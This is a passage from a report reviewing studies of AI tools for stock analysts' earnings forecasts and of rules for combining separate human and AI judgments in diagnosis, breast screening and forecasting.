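The most pessimistic study concerns Mercury, an AI tool that the financial data company FactSet launched on 14 December 2023. Mercury answers plain-language questions from FactSet's databases, draws charts and helps assemble presentations. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025) reported in *Generative AI for Analysts* that after the launch, analysts' reports drew on 40 percent more sources, covered 34 percent more topics and came out sooner, but forecast errors rose by 59 percent. In the British trial, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) similarly improved how analysts handled evidence but not their accuracy.

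The 59 percent figure is out of date. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2026), revised in September 2026, reports smaller gains of 26 percent for sources and 24 percent for topics, and replaces the 59 percent figure with a much smaller loss of accuracy.

For the revision, Xue and colleagues collected 162,862 reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept about 39,000 with a new earnings forecast, from 413 analyst teams that published both before and after Mercury's launch. They couldn't see who used Mercury, so they used software to find reports that named FactSet as a source and counted every such report after the launch as AI-assisted. FactSet's existing subscribers got Mercury at no extra cost.

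The researchers used reports that didn't cite FactSet as the comparison group and measured how much more the FactSet reports changed. For example, the number of sources in FactSet reports rose from about 19 to 24, while the number in other reports stayed roughly flat. The researchers also adjusted for differences between analysts, changes at each brokerage and how hard each company was to forecast in a given year.

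As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the analysis with reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, rival data services that were slower to build AI as deeply into analysts' work. Those reports became neither richer nor less accurate, so a general improvement in data services probably doesn't explain the results.

### How much accuracy fell

Xue and colleagues score each forecast against other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company:

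relative accuracy = (median error of the other forecasts − analyst's own error) / standard deviation of the errors

If the median error for a company is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 5 cents, an analyst who misses by 8 cents scores (10 − 8) / 5 = 0.4, close to the average in the study. After the launch, the score of FactSet reports fell by 0.157 compared with the other reports. In this example, the analyst would miss by 8.8 cents instead of 8.

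The researchers also measured each error as a share of the average analyst's error for that company. By that measure, errors rose by about 6 percent of the average, a tenth of the original figure, although the two percentages may have different bases.

The fall doesn't depend much on the method.

| Comparison | Change in relative accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.157 (−0.26 to −0.05) |
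| Reports by the same analyst in the same month | −0.184 (−0.31 to −0.06) |
| Other reports reweighted to resemble FactSet reports | −0.201 (−0.33 to −0.08) |
| Analysts who always cite FactSet against those who never do | −0.100 (−0.18 to −0.02) |
| Reports by the same analyst on the same company | −0.097 (−0.21 to 0.02) |

Two other results are less robust because they disappear when the researchers compare reports by the same analyst in the same month. In the main analysis, analysts were 3 percentage points more likely to publish an AI-assisted report within three days of an earnings announcement, and investors traded 21 percent less around such reports.

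### Did analysts have too much to read?

Xue and colleagues argue that Mercury finds information faster than busy analysts can check and weigh it. Accuracy did fall more among analysts with heavier workloads.

| Sign of a heavier workload | Change with heavier workload | Change with lighter workload | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows many companies | −0.174 | +0.044 | .029 |
| Works in a small team | −0.191 | −0.020 | .069 |
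| Revises forecasts for several companies that day | −0.205 | −0.066 | .092 |

All three differences are in the same direction, which is some support for the argument. But a two-sided test would double the p-values, and none of the differences would be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The 2025 version attributed the loss in relative accuracy to the mixture of good and bad news in AI-assisted reports, which makes them harder to sum up in one forecast. In the revised figures, the measure of mixed signals rose by 0.016 in FactSet reports after the launch, and each full unit of mixture was associated with a loss of 0.256 in relative accuracy. Multiplying the two gives a loss of 0.004, less than 3 percent of the 0.157 loss to be explained. Mixed signals therefore account for at most a small part of the loss, unless the measure is very poor.

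The researchers also trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in each report, the company's accounts and the consensus. The model's forecasts did not get worse after the launch, so they conclude that the problem was the analysts' limited attention, not the information. But from each report the model received only counts of positive and negative signals, not the facts behind them. A wrong sales figure from Mercury could therefore make an analyst's forecast worse without changing the model's.

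Other checks make some rival explanations less likely. The signals in AI-assisted reports predicted earnings as well as before, and the reports did not become more repetitive or harder to read. Reports that came out quickly lost no more accuracy than slower ones, so haste is an unlikely cause.

### Other reasons accuracy may have fallen

Some analysts in the comparison group presumably used ChatGPT or their bank's own assistant. Xue and colleagues say that this would make their estimate of the loss in accuracy too small, which is right only if those tools also lower accuracy. If the tools helped, the comparison group may have improved, and the analysts who cited FactSet could have fallen behind it without becoming less accurate.

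The mix of reports citing FactSet also changed. Their share rose from about a quarter of all reports to half, so many analysts must have begun citing FactSet in reports where they previously hadn't. When the researchers compared each analyst's reports on the same company, the loss shrank to 0.097, which could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how many of these analysts used Mercury, since a report can cite FactSet for an ordinary chart. An AI detector flagged FactSet reports somewhat more often after the launch, but the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. Two banks, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, wrote 60 percent of the reports in the study, so a change in how either one prepares its reports could have greatly affected the results.

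### Studies that found better forecasts

In *Beyond Automation* (*Journal of Accounting Research*), Shanthikumar and Yoo studied investment banks' spending on AI rather than one product. Analysts at banks that invested in AI published forecasts sooner after companies filed their annual reports, especially once companies had to file in a machine-readable format. Their forecasts were also better and bolder, particularly for companies where private information matters more and analysts can get it.

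These analysts started covering new companies and industries, and took part in more earnings calls. Shanthikumar and Yoo think AI helps analysts read public documents faster, and analysts use the time they save to find information that isn't in those documents. They got consistent results when they studied the launch of AskResearchGPT, a research assistant that Morgan Stanley built for its own staff.

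An earlier version of their work was less positive about general chatbots. It found that ChatGPT led analysts to produce more forecasts but did not improve quality as broadly as specialised systems did, according to the UC Irvine Paul Merage School of Business's *Moderating the Extremes* (2025).

Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang, in *AI-powered Analysts*, also found more accurate forecasts at brokerages that had used AI more. The benefit was larger for analysts who had followed a company for less time. The researchers credit AI with reducing analysts' known tendencies to become less accurate as they make more decisions in a day and to be too optimistic. Investors also reacted more to revisions from analysts at these brokerages, whereas Xue and colleagues' main analysis found a weaker reaction to AI-assisted reports.

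AI can also help analysts keep up with machines. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) compared analysts with an AI forecasting model they had built. When new kinds of data became available, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, analysts who covered the affected companies gained ground on the model. According to IR Magazine, the gains were concentrated at brokerages that had hired many people with AI skills.

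A ban is a cleaner test because analysts don't choose it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and Bertomeu and colleagues examined how Italian analysts performed without it. Xue and colleagues cite the result as evidence that access to ChatGPT improves accuracy. But a month is short, and losing a tool they rely on may harm analysts more than never having had it.

### Why the findings differ

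The banks' systems mainly save analysts time on documents they would have had to read anyway, while Mercury also gives them more to read. That difference could explain why Kimbrough and colleagues found that AI relieves tired analysts, while Xue and colleagues found that it hurts busy ones. This is only a plausible guess, because no study has yet given both kinds of tool to similar analysts.

The studies also measure AI use differently. Xue and colleagues classify individual reports, while the studies of banks treat every analyst at a bank alike. A bank's investment in AI is a poor guide to whether any one analyst uses it. In a 2025 survey of analysts by Christ and colleagues, 58 percent were still reluctant to use generative AI in their research, and only 9 percent said it made their forecasts more accurate.

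Banks that invest heavily in AI probably also spend more on data, staff and salaries, any of which could improve forecasts. In fund management, too, the results seem to depend on who adopts the tool. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2 to 4 percentage points more a year than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of funds gained nothing. The researchers attribute part of the gain to the hedge funds' AI specialists.

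Xue and colleagues' data also cover only an early period, ending less than eleven months after Mercury's launch, when analysts were still learning to use its first version. The AI models of the time were also weak forecasters. Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, found that GPT-4's earnings forecasts from companies' press releases were significantly less accurate than those of human analysts. Analysts therefore had less to gain from GPT-4's estimates than they would from a current model's.

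AI can also change who works as an analyst. The UC Irvine article reports that banks using AI cut back on hiring new analysts. With fewer beginners, a bank's average forecast could improve even if AI helped nobody. Losing skilled analysts could have the opposite effect. Grennan and Michaely (2021) studied an earlier wave of AI and found that analysts whose companies were most exposed to big data were more likely to leave the profession, especially the most accurate ones. Another version of their paper reports larger errors for companies with more AI coverage and attributes them to the loss of talented analysts. Xue and colleagues reduce the influence of staffing changes by studying only teams that published both before and after the launch.

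### Did forecasts become more alike?

These studies say much more about accuracy than about sameness.

Shanthikumar and Yoo's finding of bolder forecasts is the best evidence against Pfaff's fear that AI pushes analysts toward the mainstream, but bold forecasts can still be alike. Suppose five analysts using the same AI tool all raise their forecasts from the $2.00 consensus to $2.30. Their forecasts are bold but identical, and if the company earns $1.90, all five analysts have made the same mistake.

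Kimbrough and colleagues' finding about optimism suggests that AI removed a shared error. Averaging can't cancel a bias that every analyst has, so a tool that makes them all less optimistic improves both the individual forecasts and the consensus, much as the lung classifier did for the trainees.

Grennan and Michaely, by contrast, found that competition from AI made analysts' research less novel. Their study predates ChatGPT, and the analysts in it were competing with outside AI services rather than taking advice from them.

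Xue and colleagues don't report on the spread of forecasts, and their measure of accuracy would miss mistakes that analysts share. The measure subtracts the median error of other analysts, so if a tool led everyone covering a company to miss by an extra 30 cents, nobody's relative accuracy would change. The 0.157 loss therefore includes only mistakes that the other analysts didn't make.

A brokerage usually assigns one team to each company, so Morgan Stanley's analysts all use AskResearchGPT but rarely forecast the same company's earnings. An in-house tool therefore can't do much to make forecasts for a company more alike, unless rival banks build theirs on the same underlying model. FactSet sells Mercury to competing brokerages, whose analysts forecast the same earnings. If an AI tool is creating shared errors among stock analysts, it is more likely to be one like Mercury than an in-house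 tool.

Researchers could check this with data that Xue and colleagues already have. For each company, they could measure how correlated the errors are between analysts who both cite FactSet, and between analysts who don't. If the correlation rose after December 2023 only among the FactSet pairs, Mercury would be a likely cause. Researchers couldn't detect this from the consensus alone, just as they could learn little from the Metaculus crowd's forecast about how alike its members had become after ChatGPT.

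### Do AI agents herd?

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI models herd when they invest. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people. In such experiments, each investor typically has a private clue about an asset's value and can see what others have done. Investors herd when they ignore their own clue and follow the others.

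The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI investment advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. But the models could be made to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit, because copying others is sometimes the profitable choice. The models also showed some human biases.

The experiment tested models making decisions on their own, not people taking advice from models. People might ignore a model's independent advice and follow the market anyway, or many of them might follow the same model.

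Avoiding herding also doesn't guarantee independent judgments. The investors in these experiments have different private clues, so a model that relies on its own clue will often disagree with the others. Stock analysts who ask the same model about the same annual report give it the same clue, so their answers may match even though nobody copied anyone. This is a risk even when the analysts use different models, because different models share errors.

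### What before-and-after studies can't settle

None of the studies of analysts at work assigned AI at random. Adjusting for the analyst, the company and the bank removes many differences, but it doesn't account for why an analyst used AI for one report and not another. Analysts might use it when they are short of time or unsure about a company, and their forecasts would probably be worse then even without AI.

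Researchers are also running out of non-users to compare AI users with. *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 100 investors at institutions that each manage at least $500 million. Sixteen percent used AI all the time to analyse earnings call transcripts, and another 45 percent used it often. These investors are the analysts' readers, but if analysts' habits are similar, a study that began today would mostly compare one AI tool with another.

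A data company could solve the selection problem by giving a new tool to a random half of its subscribers for the first six months. It would know who used the tool, which Xue and colleagues had to guess from citations. Companies' earnings announcements would then show whether the analysts with the tool forecast more accurately and whether they had started to err in the same direction.

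## Combining expert and AI judgments made separately

In most of the trials so far, experts saw the AI's answer before finalizing their own and had to decide how far to trust it, which they often did badly. An agency could skip that step by having the analyst and the AI judge the question separately, then combining their answers with a fixed rule.

### A second person breaks the tie

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for yes-or-no questions that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

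They compared this rule with AI advice in 10 datasets from earlier studies, in which 1,229 people made more than 41,000 judgments. Physicians judged skin lesions in two of the datasets and growths found during colonoscopies in two more. In the other six, members of the public judged, for example, whether a video was a deepfake, whether a hotel review was genuine and whether an offender would be rearrested.

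The researchers simulated the rule afterwards, using the answers people had given without AI in the original studies. They took every possible pair of people who had judged the same case, treated one as the first judge and the other as the tiebreaker, and counted how often the result was right. They then compared this success rate with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

The rule did better than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). In four of the datasets, the difference could have been due to chance. In the four datasets with physicians, the gains ranged from 1.1 to 4.7 points.

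Some of the original studies had also tested advice with explanations. The rule beat this advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, roughly tied in two and lost in three. All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51 percent of the time, close to chance.

### Why the tiebreaker did better

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the two methods settle those cases differently.

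| When the person and the AI disagree | Share of all cases | Final answer right, with AI advice | Final answer right, with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People with advice mostly kept their first answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but when it was right they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. A tiebreaker has no first answer to keep. Using a tiebreaker gains 37 points on 21 percent of cases and loses 33 points on 13 percent, for a net gain of about 3.5 points, close to the 4.45 measured directly.

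The adoption rates are partly estimates because, in four datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds. But a separate study of physicians, *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), found similar rates. Physicians who were wrong at first corrected themselves after AI advice in 35 to 47 percent of cases.

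The last column of the table also shows that people and AI tend to err on the same cases. Tiebreakers were right much less often when the AI was wrong, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. If the errors were independent, tiebreakers would have been right equally often in both rows.

### Deriving the rule's accuracy

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The rule gives the right answer in three situations:

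- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability ha.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the tiebreaker is right, with probability h(1 − a)h.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the tiebreaker is right, with probability (1 − h)ah.

accuracy = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

If h is 0.7 and a is 0.8, the rule's accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826. A majority vote of two people and the AI has the same accuracy, because a third vote can't change the result once the first two agree. The rule just saves the second person's time in the 62 percent of cases where the first person and the AI agree.

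The table compares this with other methods, including advice and the tiebreaker at the success rates that Berger and colleagues measured.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 70.0% |
| One person with AI advice, at the measured rates | 75.4% |
| Majority vote of three people, independent errors | 78.4% |
| Tiebreaker rule, at the measured rates | 79.6% |
| AI alone | 80.0% |
| Tiebreaker rule, independent errors | 82.6% |

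With realistic shared errors, the rule still beats advice but no longer beats the AI alone.

The rule overrides the AI only when both people disagree with it. If errors are independent, this improves accuracy only when two people who agree are right more often than the AI. Two people who are each right 70 percent of the time are right in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84 percent, of the cases where they agree. An AI more accurate than that would do better without them. In the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people 51 percent, so with independent errors the rule would be right only 69 percent of the time.

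*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, found this in practice. In six datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting, the rule was 2 to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. The AI alone was more accurate than the rule in all six. One of the forecasting datasets paired members of the public with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 422 ForecastBench questions. Current models forecast much better, so combining their judgments with those of similar people would now reduce the AI's accuracy more.

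### Two people against one

The comparison with advice is not quite fair, because the rule adds a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while advised people decided alone. Some of the 4.45 points may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments separate.

An agency could also combine the two methods by giving the first person the AI's advice and calling a tiebreaker only if that person still disagrees with the AI. In the example above, with the measured rates, this would be right 80.7 percent of the time and need a tiebreaker in 27 percent of cases. The rule without advice would be right 79.6 percent of the time and need one in 38 percent. This assumes that tiebreakers do as well on the remaining disagreements, which may be harder than average. Berger and colleagues did not test this combination.

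The choice of tiebreaker mattered. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of people, the rule beat advice by 17 points for the weakest first judges and 5.6 for the strongest. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, the rule did slightly worse than advice. These gaps are probably exaggerated, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided judgments they fed into the rule, so some people ranked as strong through luck. Still, it makes sense for a senior analyst to handle the disagreements and leave the rest to junior colleagues.

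### Arbitration in breast screening

British breast screening already works much like the tiebreaker rule. Two readers judge each mammogram, and if they disagree, other readers arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with an AI tool from Google. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that needed it.

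Screening with AI was about as accurate as screening with two human readers. With AI, the process caught 49.2 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8 percent of women without cancer, compared with 48.0 and 96.5 percent without AI. The shares of cancers caught are low because the total includes cancers that doctors found only in the following three years. The AI cut mammogram readings by 46 percent but raised arbitrations by 53 percent. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, readers would still save about 40 percent of their time.

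The AI could have helped more. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 65.4 percent of the cancers, compared with 55.7 percent for two human readers, but arbitration removed nearly all of that lead. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended recalling the woman. However, in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place.

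These arbitrators could see the AI's assessment and said they were dissatisfied with it in 87 percent of the 93 cases. The tiebreakers in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues did not know that an AI was involved, so a live version of the rule may gain less if tiebreakers know which answer came from the AI. Software could easily hide the source of each answer. In a live British screening study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the routine readers and their arbitrator could not see the AI's opinion. Only the senior readers who reviewed cases that the AI alone had flagged for recall could see it.

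### Mixed groups of physicians and models

The tiebreaker rule doesn't work for most diagnoses, because two judges who disagree may both be wrong and the tiebreaker may name a third disease. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined ranked lists of diagnoses instead. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where physicians practise diagnosis, and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had made for those cases. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

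Software matched every diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one. Each diagnosis got 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight based on how accurate the list's source had been on other cases. If a physician lists pneumonia and then bronchitis, a model lists a pulmonary embolism and then pneumonia, and both have a weight of 1, pneumonia gets 1.5 points, the embolism 1 and bronchitis 0.5. Pneumonia ranks first in the combined list, although only the physician put it first.

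One physician and one model together did better than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, yet adding a single physician improved every one of them.

Physicians could help the models because the two made different mistakes. When a model's list left out the right diagnosis, a physician named it in 30 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the model. A physician and a model were also less likely than two models to have put the same disease first when both were wrong. A physician is therefore a better check on a model than a second model is, which fits the evidence that different models share errors.

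The groups existed only in the researchers' calculations. The platform's editors choose cases partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in ordinary practice. Two of the researchers founded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The models are old, and physicians probably have less to add to newer ones.

### Averaging forecasts

Probabilities don't require a tiebreaker because they can be averaged, as Mandel and colleagues did with analysts' probabilities in the British trial. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared averaging with having people advise the AI. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament, then received the human crowd's median forecast and could revise their own.

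| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average of human and machine forecasts | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The models improved when they saw the human median, but averaging the human and AI judgments did slightly better, by 0.01. The researchers decided to make this comparison after seeing the data. Their significance test also counted three runs on each question as independent evidence, so it overstates how certain the difference is.

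Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, ran a larger test on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models had a Brier score of 0.095, clearly worse than the existing forecasts' 0.076. Yet a weighted combination of the existing forecasts and the models' forecasts scored 0.073, an improvement of 3.35 percent (1.80 to 4.90). When a model saw the existing forecast first, the most it could add to that forecast fell by about half. A model that has seen the existing forecast tends to repeat part of it, like the AI that repeated physicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

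The weights matter when one source is much better than the other. Douven found that his crowd of models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market. A plain average of two such sources beats the better one only if their errors correlate below about 0.35, and errors on yes-or-no questions usually correlate more than that. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, the models got a combined weight of about 20 percent on the questions with the fewest traders or forecasters and 3 percent on those with the most. If the market forecast is 70 percent and the models' forecast is 55 percent, giving the models a 20 percent weight moves the combined forecast to 67 percent, while a 3 percent weight leaves it almost unchanged from the market's.

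The models made these forecasts after the events had happened, although the researchers used only questions from after each model's training data ended. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the improvement was similar in size but could have been due to chance.

When the AI is much better than the people, combining their judgments can produce worse results than using the AI alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the prospects of new ventures in which Gemini 2.5 Pro alone did better than its combination with the best human expert, and better than every larger group the researchers tried. But the researchers identified the best model from the results, which an agency choosing a model in advance couldn't do.

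### What these rules leave out

Berger and colleagues argue that their rule keeps people accountable, because each final answer is one that at least one person chose independently. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes uses. But a person can choose an answer without being responsible for the decision. If the AI and a tiebreaker outvote the analyst who knows the country best, it is unclear who should defend the conclusion to a minister.

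The rule also never checks an answer on which the first person and the AI agree. In the 10 datasets, the AI was wrong in 23 percent of cases. This included 13 percent where the first person disagreed with it and 10 percent where both were wrong and nobody else checked the answer. If a foreign government deceived both the analyst and the AI, their answer would go unchecked in the same way.

Collecting judgments separately keeps the AI's errors out of people's opinions, but not out of the final decisions. When the AI was wrong, the combining rule was 17 points less accurate than unaided people, while advised people were about 5 points less accurate. An agency that used the rule with the same AI everywhere would therefore make more of its mistakes on the same cases than one whose analysts received the AI's advice. But it would have a record of its analysts' own judgments, which could reveal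 the problem once the outcomes were known.

A rule that only counts votes also ignores reasons. An analyst who has read a decisive document gets one vote, the same as an AI that hasn't seen it. The rule doesn't allow the kind of discussion students had in the experiment by Gürçay and colleagues, and it gives policymakers no argument to examine.

Many intelligence questions don't suit a vote. Converting the Abbottabad estimates to yes or no would have made 60 and 95 percent the same answer. An analyst, an AI and a tiebreaker asked who lived in the compound could have given three different answers. The analyst and the AI could still list hypotheses independently, but someone would then have to weigh both lists, and the AI would again be advising a person.
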